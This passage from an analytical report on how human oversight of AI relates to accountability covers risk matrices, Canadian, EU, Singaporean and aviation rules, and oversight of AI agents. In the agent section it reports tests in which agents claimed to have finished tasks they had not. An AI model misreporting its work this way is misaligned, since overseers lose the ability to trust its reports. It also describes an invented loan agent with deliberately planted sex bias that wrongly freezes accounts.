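If the critics are right, evidence from experiments and real cases should show most of the following:

- Overseers let many wrong outputs through even when they know that catching them is their job, and training helps only a little.
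- After a sudden and public failure, people blame the overseer more than her actual control justifies.
- Adding an overseer reduces the blame that falls on the organisation, even if she can't change anything.
- Organisations with overseers test their systems less, or accept worse ones.
- Assessors treat the presence of an overseer as evidence that an organisation is accountable.

Poor performance by overseers would not prove the critics' case. If recruiters miss most errors but courts and the public still blame the employer, oversight is a weak safeguard but does not shift the blame. If recruiters catch most errors but take the blame for the rest, the employer should treat them more fairly and keep them as overseers.

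## Whether the relation changes with the place of use

Whether overseers are blamed may depend on where they work. The critics' examples come from cockpits, police stations, job centres and a test car, and conclusions about pilots may not apply to recruiters. Nearly everyone who writes about human oversight agrees that the place of use matters, but they can mean different things by this.

Hardly anyone disputes that the amount and form of human oversight vary with the place of use. A bank might check every large loan but only one in fifty small ones. A doctor approves each diagnosis, while an engineer watches a power station's software and steps in when something looks wrong. The controversial claim is that the relation between oversight and accountability also varies, so that an overseer in a hospital contributes something different to accountability than an overseer in a call centre.

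If only the amount and form of accountability and oversight vary with the place of use, an assessor can ask every organisation the same questions and expect stricter answers where the stakes are high. Some of the questions also have to change if the relation between the two varies.

### Matching the arrangement to the risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a way to choose between the three arrangements of oversight. An organisation rates its system on two scales. *Influence* is the weight that the system's output carries compared with other evidence, such as expert judgement. *Consequence* is the potential impact of a wrong decision, taking into account how severe and how probable the harm is and whether anybody could detect the error in time. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

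| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| **Medium influence** | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| **Low influence** | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

High risk calls for a human-in-command, medium to medium-high risk for a human-in-the-loop, and low to medium risk for a human-on-the-loop. Software that recommends whether to approve bank loans rates high for both its influence and the consequences of a mistake, so a loan officer or risk manager should be in command. Software that predicts which students will struggle also has high influence, but Kandikatla and Radeljić rate the consequences of a mistake as medium, so a counsellor or teacher should check the predictions and talk to the students before acting. Software that schedules patients' appointments has medium influence and low consequences,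 so staff need only watch for anomalies.

The scheme is easy to use but less definite than it looks. Medium risk seems to fall under two arrangements, so an organisation in one of the three "medium" cells could pick the cheaper one. Kandikatla and Radeljić also write that credit approval typically needs a human-in-the-loop, but they assign a human-in-command in their own loan example. This is partly a difference in terminology. Their human-in-command decides when the bank should use the software and also approves or overrides individual loans, which the EU expert group would call human-in-the-loop.

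A bigger problem is that the matrix doesn't account for how quickly an overseer must act. Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest that when a self-driving car has to avoid a collision, a person should confirm the manoeuvre or have strict command over it. But in the Uber crash, the warning came too late for the driver to confirm anything. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that oversight can delay urgent decisions, but an organisation that follows the matrix would still assign the most demanding oversight to some systems whose overseers have no time for it.

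The matrix produces only an oversight arrangement. Kandikatla and Radeljić expect a human-in-command to ensure accountability at the governance level. However, with moral crumple zones in mind, they also warn that putting people into the decision cycle does not settle who is accountable and may create new gaps. They call for clear frameworks of responsibility but don't vary these with the risk. A rejected borrower and a patient whose appointment was mixed up therefore get different overseers, and it is unclear where either could complain.

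### Canada's impact levels

The Canadian government has a rule of this kind that also covers accountability. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into use. The assessment is an online questionnaire that weights answers on matters such as the system's design, its data and the type of decision. The score places the system on a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact), according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

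At higher levels, people must be more involved in the decisions, and the type of peer review changes. Systems at level 1 need no peer review. According to Osler, a Canadian law firm, the level can also determine whether the department needs approval from its deputy head, the civil servant who runs it, or from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Both have much the same role as the city council in Green's model.

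In Canada, oversight and outside scrutiny increase together because both rise with the stakes. A researcher who compared Canadian departments might therefore wrongly conclude that one produces the other. The EU list's rule that less oversight calls for stricter governance is consistent with this pattern, because the rule compares systems with similar risks, whereas the Canadian levels compare systems with different risks.

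Other parts of accountability stay the same at every level. People affected by a decision must be able to challenge it, and the department must publish the results of its assessment. According to the Government of Canada's text of the directive, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official named by the deputy head, is responsible for doing this. If the department buys the system from a company, the department is still responsible for complying.

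A department also can't avoid these duties by adding an overseer. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply even where an officer makes the final decision. This closes the loophole that Green found in rules on "solely" automated decisions. The Government of Canada also says that a department can't get a lower impact level by carrying out the safeguards that its level requires.

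The questionnaire is the weak point, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about its system's effects could therefore end up with less oversight and scrutiny than it needs.

### Aviation and biometric identification

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how people and machines divide the work. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works in a team with people, and Level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the human end user may be somewhere else or not present at all. EASA proposed guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply that guidance to separate areas of aviation law, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace. It has explored Level 3 in a concept paper. EASA describes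 its approach as human-centred and risk-based in a summary for other aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

The levels describe only who does what, but they indirectly affect who must explain an accident. At Level 1, there is a pilot or controller whom investigators can question and newspapers can blame. With an absent end user, which is close to what Chiodo and colleagues call human-out-of-the-loop, investigators would have to start with the airline, the manufacturer or whoever approved the system. The investigators would still be a forum, but they would be questioning a different actor. A change in the form of oversight can therefore change who has to answer, even if somebody still has to.

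Article 14(5) of the AI Act instead changes the amount of oversight for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This is a large exception because a false match in these areas can lead to people losing their liberty.

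The second verifier does not add a forum, and the deployer keeps the same duties as before. But under Article 12, the system must be able to record who the verifiers were. An investigator could then ask each verifier what they saw, which makes the second check more useful for accountability than an unrecorded one. The record could also make the verifiers easier to blame, as happened to the Detroit detective whose department relied on a false match.

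### When the law on responsibility decides the form

Organisations may also change the arrangement over time. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, nearly all participants agreed that human-in-the-loop is the current default, and many expected a move towards human-on-the-loop. One participant from the energy industry supported keeping people in the loop but thought organisations could "incrementally release the human" as they gained confidence in a system.

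Another participant, who discussed defence surveillance, faced a stricter constraint. National law requires human responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions, which rules out human-on-the-loop oversight whatever the technology can do. The participant thought the law would change rapidly in an active conflict.

The energy company can loosen its oversight when it has good enough evidence that the system works. Such evidence would make no difference for the defence organisation, because the law already requires a human to be responsible, and the form of oversight follows from that. This is some evidence that the relation between accountability and oversight itself varies, although it comes from only two interviewees. The view that oversight is a part of accountability also fits defence much better than energy.

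### Public bodies have more people to answer to

Accountability can also change while oversight stays much the same. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, explains what each of the EU list's seven requirements should mean for public bodies, mainly in Australia. The oversight requirement changes little. Public servants and the public should both be able to make informed decisions, and there should be human oversight. On accountability, Andrews adds that auditors should be able to trace a system's decisions to the law behind them. The people affected should get an explanation in real time and an appeal that is easy to use, and the results of appeals should lead to improvements in the system.

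Public bodies must answer to parliament, auditors-general and the public. Governments can also fine people, imprison them and take away their children, and people cannot choose to deal with a different government. Suppose a recruiter leaves a supermarket for a ministry that uses the same hiring tool. She may have the same screen and the same power to change a score, but an auditor-general can examine the ministry's records, and a member of parliament can ask the minister about them.

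Andrews also recommends rules on where governments can't use machine learning. If people must be able to contest a decision, a system that may give different outputs for the same inputs is a poor choice. Better overseers would not solve this problem, so accountability limits which systems the government may use.

However, one of Andrews's own examples suggests that the line between public and private is not so sharp. A single mother renting a home in Connecticut could not get permission for her disabled son to move in with her, because a screening tool from the company CoreLogic had flagged him without giving reasons. The cause was a shoplifting charge that the authorities had already dropped. He stayed in a nursing home a year longer than he needed to. Although the tool came from a private company, the family needed an explanation and an appeal as badly as someone denied a benefit by a government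 office.

### Goldenfein's three kinds of overseer

The clearest argument that the relation varies comes from the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), he argues that the law uses overseers as "final decision-makers", "system operators" or "supply chain inputs". He is due to present the paper in Singapore at a conference scheduled for 10 and 11 December 2026 (NUS Law, *Call for Papers*).

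His classification is based on how organisations arrange the work, rather than on how close a person is to each output. In each form, the overseer has a different relationship to the organisation that controls the automation and its purposes. She also has a different kind of agency, with different consequences for accountability. His abstract does not define the three forms in detail, but the examples in earlier sections suggest how they might differ:

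- A loan officer who signs each rejection is a **final decision-maker**. Borrowers can ask for her reasons, and a court can ask whether she really made the decision, as in the SCHUFA case about credit scores.
- A safety driver in a test car is a **system operator**. She doesn't need a reason for every turn the car makes, but after a crash, her employer or a criminal court may ask whether she was watching.
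- A temporary worker who clears flagged cases for an outside contractor is probably a **supply-chain input**. The company buys her checking as part of a service. She answers to the contractor for her speed and error rate, and the people whose cases she checks are unlikely to know that she exists.

All three are trained humans who can intervene, so an organisation could describe any of them as its human oversight. But a person harmed by a wrong output would have to proceed differently in each case. She could challenge the loan officer's reasons directly. After a crash, she would need records of what the driver and the car did. In the contractor's case, she would first have to find out that somebody had checked her file.

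Goldenfein also argues that managers can use rules on oversight to balance compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability. If he is right, which of the three forms of oversight an organisation has depends on its managers as well as its sector. A bank could turn its loan officers into operators by letting the software reject applicants unless somebody objects within an hour. The bank would still have human oversight, but it might no longer have an officer who could give a borrower her own reasons for the rejection. An assessor should therefore treat the form of oversight as a choice that the bank has to justify.

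### Four domains compared

Gaube and colleagues tried their template for planning oversight in four domains. The results show how much the overseer's position can differ:

| Domain | Who oversees individual outputs | How fast they must act | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: software scores video interviews | A hiring manager | Before choosing whom to invite, with many applicants and limited time | The manager reports to a group leader, and exchanges reports with technicians and compliance officers |
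| Air traffic control: software predicts flight paths and collisions | Controllers and their supervisors | Continuously, while the aircraft are in the air | Supervisors report incidents to internal safety, design and legal teams, who inform regulators if necessary |
| Insulin delivery: a pump adjusts doses automatically | The patient, or sometimes a parent or school nurse | At any hour, when an alarm sounds or symptoms appear | Clinicians review the patient's data about every three months, and regulators control the devices |
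| Medical diagnosis: software flags bleeding in head scans | The radiologist who reports on the scan | While reading the scan, often in an emergency | Radiologists report discrepancies within the hospital, and outside bodies can restrict the tool or impose sanctions |

These are illustrations written by people who know each field, not audits of real organisations. The researchers deliberately kept the differences in how each group filled in the template, so if a regulator appears in the hospital's case but not in the employer's, this may reflect what each group chose to write down.

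In the hiring case, the software rates applicants' suitability from 0 to 100 per cent, based on recordings of their answers. It was trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound causes transcription errors, and more of them if English is not the applicant's first language. The hiring manager gets a warning about such errors and can ignore the score. A technician looks for patterns across groups of applicants, and compliance officers decide whether the problems others report concern fairness.

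When the researchers wrote down these roles, they noticed a risk of diffused responsibility between two formally designated overseers. They don't name the two, but the technician and a compliance officer are likely candidates, because either can stop the software and both must use their own discretion about when to do so. If scores for non-native speakers start to fall, the technician may wait for a ruling on fairness while the compliance officer waits for a technical diagnosis. A second overseer can make the organisation less accountable here, because each can blame the other. The researchers concluded that the employer needed clearer roles and accountability mechanisms.

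Air traffic control has a similar risk, since it may be unclear whether a controller or her supervisor should act. But the control systems log everything a controller does, including her conversations with pilots and supervisors. If neither she nor her supervisor intervenes, investigators can reconstruct what each knew and said. In the hiring case, the overseers document their work by reporting to one another, so much less may be left for an outsider to examine. Confusion about oversight therefore damages accountability more in hiring, even though mistakes in air traffic control can be far deadlier.

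Insulin delivery is the strongest evidence that the relation between accountability and oversight varies with the place of use. An automated insulin pump adjusts the patient's insulin in the background, often while she sleeps, and she can override its suggestions or switch it off. She uses the system, oversees it and suffers if it fails. If she sleeps through an alarm, it makes little sense to say that she must account for this to the person harmed, because she is that person, but the manufacturer and her clinic may owe her an explanation.

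Her role as overseer may weaken her position. The pump automatically records what she did, so if it gives her a dangerous dose, the manufacturer can check whether she ignored a warning. An assessor who counted her ability to intervene in favour of the manufacturer's accountability would get the relation backwards. But if a school nurse watches the same pump for a child, the more familiar relation returns, because the nurse may well have to answer to the parents and the school. The relation can therefore change even when the sector and the device stay the same.

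The radiologist has much the same authority to override the software as the patient has to override the pump, but she signs a report about someone else's body. She must meet professional standards, and the patient may bring a negligence claim. In Goldenfein's terms, she is a final decision-maker. Some hospitals send scans taken at night to outside firms, which may use different AI systems. A radiologist at one of these firms makes the same kind of judgement, but to the hospital she is closer to a supply-chain input. If she misses a bleed, the patient may have to find out which firm read the scan and which software it used.

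"Oversight" and "accountability" mean the same thing across the four domains, and Bovens's questions about who must explain what to whom make sense in each. The answers differ in the role they give the overseer. The radiologist may have to account for her own judgement, while the controller's logged actions are also evidence about how her organisation works. The patient is mainly somebody to whom others must explain themselves. The link between the two requirements therefore varies in practice, but this doesn't show that they are different concepts in different places.

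### Whether one definition can serve every place

One could object that too much attention to these differences would make assessment impossible. If hospitals and employers each define oversight differently, an auditor can't compare them, and an organisation can describe whatever it already does as the right approach for its sector. Gaube and colleagues argue that people struggle to design and evaluate oversight partly because they lack a common understanding of it. Andrews similarly argues that ethics frameworks without measurable minimum requirements are likely to produce systems that are inconsistent with each other.

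Some definitions of human oversight are general. The EDPS's definition requires only one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The patient with the insulin pump would meet it, as would the radiologist, the controller and the hiring manager. General checklists can also be used in settings they weren't written for. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, recommends to companies a checklist on human intervention that the EDPS wrote for EU institutions.

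Goldenfein would object to this generality. He criticises researchers for treating oversight as "generic and unitary", which hides what it does in a particular organisation. He says some draw general conclusions from highly stylised experiments, and others defend human agency without looking at any real example of automation. The definition that lets an auditor compare the patient with the radiologist also hides that the patient is owed an explanation and the radiologist may have to give one.

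A general definition can also lead an assessor to the wrong remedy. Sztandar-Sztanderska, in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on welfare offices has concentrated on the mental limitations that make caseworkers rely too much on automated systems, and has neglected their surroundings. An assessor with the same focus might see that caseworkers rarely change the system's decisions and recommend training against automation bias. The training would have achieved little in the Polish job centres where managers discouraged such changes.

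This is a good reason to supplement a general definition, but not to drop it. Gaube and colleagues used the same headings in all four domains and still found different overseers, deadlines and reporting lines. An assessment list could do the same for accountability by having every organisation state who can demand an explanation from the overseer, who can demand one from the organisation, and whether the overseer is also the person at risk. An auditor could then compare the answers across sectors, and a manufacturer of insulin pumps could not present its patients' vigilance as its own accountability. These questions would make the list longer, and the organisations that tested the EU's first version already found it too long.

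## AI agents that act without step-by-step approval

An AI agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without approval of each one. It is much less clear what the person overseeing it should check than it is for a radiologist checking a scan or an air traffic controller checking a predicted flight path. An agent may take hundreds of small actions a day. Most do no harm on their own, but they can add up to something nobody would have approved.

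Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on anything that needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each one, she would be reading all her mail again and would gain little from the agent.

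The leader could review summaries instead, but these come too late to prevent some harms. Suppose the agent declines several students' requests for supervision in one week. Each refusal is reasonable, because students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the slots. But together the refusals leave the students without supervision, which the leader would never have wanted. A count of declined meetings may not reveal this, and even if it does, the students have already missed the help.

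This strains accountability as well as oversight. When a student complains, the leader can truthfully say that she saw none of the refusals before the agent sent them. An employer who said the same about a hiring tool would seem to be admitting neglect, but the leader was using the agent as its makers intended.

### Approving every step

Some organisations ask people to approve an agent's steps, which tends to wear the overseer down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users click through one request after another until they stop paying attention to what they are approving. Part of the problem is that the user and the overseer are often the same person, who wants the task finished and is delayed by every request she examines properly.

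The damage can also last, because the more an agent does, the less its overseer practises the work and the worse she gets at spotting mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Much of their other evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots, so it is hard to say how quickly agents have this effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberately pausing the agent's work, rotating overseers and giving them practice to preserve their skills. These measures may well help, but they take some of the time the agent saves.

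### Rules first, inspection afterwards

Baum and colleagues propose moving most of the human work to before and after the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. The research-group leader begins by writing a "normative agenda" for the agent. It covers:

- what the agent should pursue, such as answering routine mail within a day;
- what it may and may not do, such as never accepting an invitation that involves travel;
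- what it should take into account when the rules don't settle a case, such as her commitment to her students;
- when it must hand a decision back to her, for example because a request is unlike any it has handled before.

The agent works within these limits. She then reads the records of what it did and why, and revises the agenda. After the week of refusals, she might add that supervision comes before interviews.

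Inspection can also reveal standards she had never put into words. In another part of the example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, with a sensible reason each time. When she sees the whole list, she realises she wants stricter confidentiality than her institution demands. She has to write this down because the agent can't pick it up from conversation and from working in the group, as a human assistant might have.

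The leader still intervenes while the agent is working, but mainly on occasions she chose in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so people must assess its work while it runs. Baum and colleagues agree that no agenda is complete, and rely on repeated revision to improve it. Repeated revision is probably good enough for correspondence, where the leader can apologise to a student and offer another date. If an agent can transfer money or delete records, its first mistake may already be a disaster, so somebody should still approve those actions.

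The method also requires software in which the agenda preserves the reasons behind the rules, the leader can compare the agent's actions with the agenda, and her revisions take effect promptly. Recorded justifications are useless if there are too many for a person to read. The leader also can't rely on the agent's reports alone, because Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They doubt that present systems meet these requirements, and think that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents until the systems do.

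### A duty to answer without fault

Suppose the leader wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the records every week, but a student lost supervision in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues think the leader still owes the student an answer, although on many theories of responsibility nobody is responsible, because nobody was at fault or in control. They call this duty to explain and justify a harm *strict moral answerability*. It applies even without fault, because the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. "Strict" comes from criminal law, where some offences require no intention or negligence.

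The argument starts from a supervisor's duty to guard against neglecting her students. When an AI agent acts for her, she fulfils this duty by writing, checking and revising its agenda. If neglect harms a student anyway, people can ask her how she tried to prevent it, even if she did everything right.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity, in the situation at hand, to respond to the reasons against what they did. The leader had no such opportunity, because she couldn't have foreseen the harm. Kiener, whose work the account builds on, replies that taking precautions against a type of harm is a way of responding to those reasons. The leader had plenty of opportunity to take precautions. This reply is convincing when the type of harm is familiar, as neglect of students is, but less so when nobody had thought of the danger, unless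 one describes the type so broadly that almost any harm falls under it.

The leader can owe the student an answer without deserving blame. She may justify the refusals, or admit that the agenda had a gap but show that she could not reasonably have known about it. She may also reply that the agent didn't cause the harm, or that preventing it was never part of her role. If none of these replies applies, she can apologise. The student is entitled to a reply even if the records are too poor to show why the agent declined.

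This comes close to the accountability that Bovens describes, because a particular person can demand an explanation and judge it. The consequences are less definite. A bad answer may lead to blame, but Baum and colleagues leave the question of compensation open.

They also connect oversight to responsibility unusually closely. In their view, a person who genuinely oversees an agent in this way is already fulfilling her responsibility to prevent harm, so there is no need for a separate theory of responsibility. The agenda controls the agent and also gives others a standard for judging the leader. But the student is owed an answer even when oversight is perfect, so an assessor who found the agenda excellent would still have to check whether anyone replies to complaints.

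### Who answers for which failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. In the correspondence example, they might look like this:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never writes down that students take priority | The leader |
| Translation | She writes it down, with sensible exceptions, but the software reduces it to a crude rule | The provider |
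| Compliance | The software represents the rule correctly, but the agent declines the students anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The records show the pattern, but she skips her review | The leader, or the provider if its software makes the records unreadable |

The leader can be blamed for a careless specification or inspection. When the provider's software fails, she may still owe the student an answer, and the provider owes one too. Baum and colleagues argue that both can be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. In principle, this prevents the leader and the provider from using each other as an excuse, but the student still has to find out whom to ask first. Baum and colleagues describe this as a problem of governance.

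### Luck and the illusion of control

The account must address moral luck, in which events beyond people's control affect how others judge them. Two research-group leaders might write the same agenda with the same care. One leader's students book meetings weeks ahead and get supervision, while the other's ask the night before and go without it.

Baum and colleagues accept that the second leader is unlucky, and regard some exposure to luck as part of having any role. Both leaders are answerable for whatever their agents do within that role. Luck affects whether an answer succeeds as a justification or an excuse, but bad luck alone doesn't show that the agenda was inadequate. This protects the second leader only if the people judging her can tell an unlucky rule from a careless one, which is difficult once they know the outcome.

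The other danger is an illusion of control, which Baum and colleagues call "oversight theatre". An organisation could write an agenda, hold an inspection every Friday and file the minutes without changing what its agent does. They think their account makes this easier to recognise, but they don't claim to prevent it. A real agenda contains reasons, a real inspection covers patterns across many actions, and the leader remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork.

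The leader still needs time to read the records, and the people affected need a recognised right to complain and the means to use it. An organisation that provides neither could keep detailed records and still have very little oversight.

### Three hundred loan proposals a day

The theory is about one person supervising her own agents. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work to cover an institution in her position, or several people sharing the oversight. This limit is important because assessment lists are mostly for organisations.

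*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses an invented case in which a finance company uses an agent to manage loans. The agent reads repayment histories, drafts reminders and proposes measures such as easier terms, debt collection or freezing an account. A human reviews about three hundred proposals a day.

The company has no record of borrowers' sex, but the agent infers it from names and addresses while composing its messages. It then proposes harsh measures more often for borrowers it classifies as women. In a simulated log of 6,000 accounts, the difference is 6 percentage points among borrowers with similar risk. The agent also misclassifies 902 borrowers, of whom 314 face a harsh measure, so a man can lose access to his account because the agent classified him as a woman. Darapaneni and colleagues planted the bias in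 the data to show that an audit could find it, so these figures do not show how often real agents discriminate.

The reviewer approves the wrongful freezes because she sees one proposal at a time, and the bias shows only across many. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that the company is still accountable for the freezes, because oversight is a control and her approval doesn't transfer accountability to her. They regard her as a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures she had little power to prevent, and they treat her approvals as evidence that the company designed its oversight badly. They admit that no court has yet decided how to divide responsibility between a company and the person who reviews its agent's proposals.

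Under this scheme, a reviewer who adopts a recommendation is still answerable for whether she used her judgement, and so is whoever gave her the authority.

The company failed at specification, one of the four kinds of failure, if nobody told the agent not to infer protected characteristics. It failed at inspection, another of the four, if nobody compared the agent's proposals for men and women. The reviewer was assigned neither task. With fewer proposals, she could read each one more carefully, but she still wouldn't know how the proposals for men and women compared.

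### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and published a revised version in May. Human oversight comes under "Make humans meaningfully accountable", one of the framework's four parts. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

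IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions or when an agent behaves unusually. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the organisation can require reviewers to record their reasons. If no reviewer is available, the system can refuse the action by default.

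Setting the checkpoints still takes some judgement. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, and if the research-group leader applied this literally, she would again have to approve every reply. The technology company Tencent sets different approval rules for different actions in its coding agent. The agent can read files without approval, while permission to edit them lasts for one session. If a command looks suspicious, the agent needs fresh approval even if the user has already allowed similar commands.

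IMDA also recommends auditing the reviewers. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change a proposed action and how quickly they respond. At the finance company, this tracking would reveal a reviewer who approved 299 of 300 proposals in a few seconds each. She might have rejected so few because the proposals were good, so the company should recheck a sample of her approvals, as Darapaneni and colleagues suggest.

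The framework divides duties among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. Contracts should settle the duties of outside suppliers. PwC Singapore, for example, uses agents to draft reports. Its staff check the drafts, but a separate "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for making sure the oversight exists. If the finance company had such an owner, it would be harder to treat the reviewer as the only person responsible.

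However, IMDA holds both organisations and the people who oversee agents accountable, so its framework doesn't rule out blaming the reviewer. This division of duties also leaves out the borrower. IMDA asks organisations to give users enough information to hold them accountable, but a person whose account an agent froze may never have used the agent.

It is also unclear who should pay for the harm. At the launch, the minister Josephine Teo called it "too early" to settle liability for agents, though consumer protection law still applies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. Rajah & Tann Asia's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* reports that an IMDA working group of more than 20 members of the legal community later agreed that AI agents are not legal persons. Rahmat Lim's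 *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* explains that the group left open who bears the loss when everyone took the relevant safeguards and the agent still did something unforeseeable. Under strict moral answerability, somebody would owe the victim an explanation in such a case, but might not owe any money.

### Which of the EU list's questions still work

An organisation can answer most of the EU list's thirteen oversight and accountability questions for an agent. The questions on training, ethics boards, outside guidance and third-party reports need little change. The question on redress suits agents rather well, because the High-Level Expert Group on AI included in it wrong decisions by a system that works perfectly. An example is a refusal that leaves a student without supervision although nobody made a mistake.

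The main difficulty is with questions that assume a clear decision or a single moment to intervene. Four of them would need new wording, perhaps along these lines:

| Present question | Problem with an agent | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Which arrangement of oversight applies? | A "decision cycle" could be one email or a week's work | Which actions need approval, which follow rules written in advance, and who writes the rules? |
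| Are there detection and response mechanisms? | Checks on single actions miss harm that builds up | Who examines patterns of actions, how often, and what have they put right? |
| Is there a stop button or procedure? | Stopping the agent doesn't recall the messages it has sent | Who can stop it, what happens to unfinished tasks, and which actions can they reverse? |
| Do mechanisms make audits easier? | A log of actions may not show who had control | Do the records show which rules applied, who could have intervened and when? |

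The replacements for detection and stopping follow *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which recommends measuring what overseers detect, how well they intervene and whether the situation recovers, not just whether an approval step exists. The replacement for audits draws on *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), which says that records can't support a judgement on liability unless they show who controlled each part of the work and when intervention was possible. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends that logs reveal tampering and that organisations keep past versions of their policies. Otherwise, the research-group leader could add the rule about students after the complaint and claim that it had always been there.

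On the first question, human-on-the-loop is a useful option because it means intervening at the design stage and monitoring afterwards, which is fairly close to writing an agenda and inspecting the results. But the leader writes her agenda after buying the software, so she could choose this option only if configuring an agent counts as designing it.

Some questions elsewhere in the list also become more important. Under human agency, the organisation says whether people know that a decision comes from an algorithm. A student who thinks that the leader personally declined her request has no reason to report a fault in the agent. Under the requirement on society, the organisation says whether the system could make workers lose their skills. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, this loss would also weaken oversight, because overseers need those skills to notice mistakes.

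The new wording would still not establish who is responsible for the agent. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, is building an internal register of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The EU list could similarly require a named person responsible for each agent and an address where the student or borrower can write to that person.

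## Whether people who use the lists tell the two apart

Better questions about AI agents would help only if the people answering them understood what each question was for. An employer's team might answer yes to a question about accountability because a recruiter checks the scores. Critics of human oversight expect assessors to confuse oversight with accountability in this way.

None of the studies below measures how often assessors confuse accountability with human oversight, so the evidence is indirect. Completed copies of the EU list are especially hard to interpret because its questions are already sorted under seven headings. A team that describes its stop button under oversight and its audits under accountability may just be following the form. The reasons people give for their answers, and how they sort problems when they have to do it themselves, are more revealing.

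### Why one team dropped the question on redress

Some of the most detailed reasons come from an assessment of SMIRK, a research prototype that makes a car brake for pedestrians. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a person. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) assesses the system on behalf of an imaginary company that sells it to a carmaker. Two of the eight authors drafted the answers, two revised them with ethics in mind, and the other four checked them from the industry's perspective. All eight had taken part in workshops for the project developing SMIRK.

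They kept all five questions on human oversight. They dropped several on human agency, such as those about people becoming attached to a system, because a driver deals with the whole car rather than one braking component. They also left out accessibility, which they considered the carmaker's job, and the whole requirement on society and the environment, which they found too broad for a supplier. Of the eight accountability questions, they dropped only the one on redress, reasoning that the driver "remains ultimately responsible" for the car.

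This answer comes close to treating a human in control as a substitute for accountability. The question is about people the system harms, and knowing that the driver is responsible for her car doesn't show them how to get redress. Borg and colleagues think the main danger is that SMIRK will brake for a pedestrian who isn't there and another car will hit the driver's car from behind. They also note that there is no procedure for aborting SMIRK's split-second decisions. The driver would therefore be responsible for braking that she didn't choose and couldn't prevent, much like the people in Elish's moral crumple zones.

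The people in the crash could probably claim on somebody's insurance or sue the carmaker, so leaving out redress may do little harm in this case. But job applicants have no equivalent of motor insurance, and an employer could use the same reasoning to leave out redress, arguing that its recruiters are responsible for the rejections.

The main overseers are the supplier's developers, not the driver. Borg and colleagues classify the arrangement as human-on-the-loop and want to train these developers in oversight. In the first two of four planned versions, the car has no network connection, so the developers would not receive data on how it brakes on the road. Even in the later versions, they could learn about needless braking only if drivers reported it, for example by pressing a feedback button.

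Borg and colleagues complain that the accountability questions overlap with those on safety and transparency. They would merge auditability with transparency, move the questions on risk training and outside reports to safety, and rename what remains of risk management "Ethics and Process Management". They could apparently tell accountability from oversight, but had trouble seeing what accountability added to good safety engineering. This is understandable in an industry where suppliers already use external auditors to assess their safety evidence.

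### What the scores can show

Two other studies used the online version of the EU list, with its chart and recommendations. The first was part of SHAPES, a European project that tests technology for people over 60 living at home. In *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023) asked the leaders of three pilots to complete the list, so one person answered for each pilot. The researchers then discussed the results with the pilots' partners in workshops.

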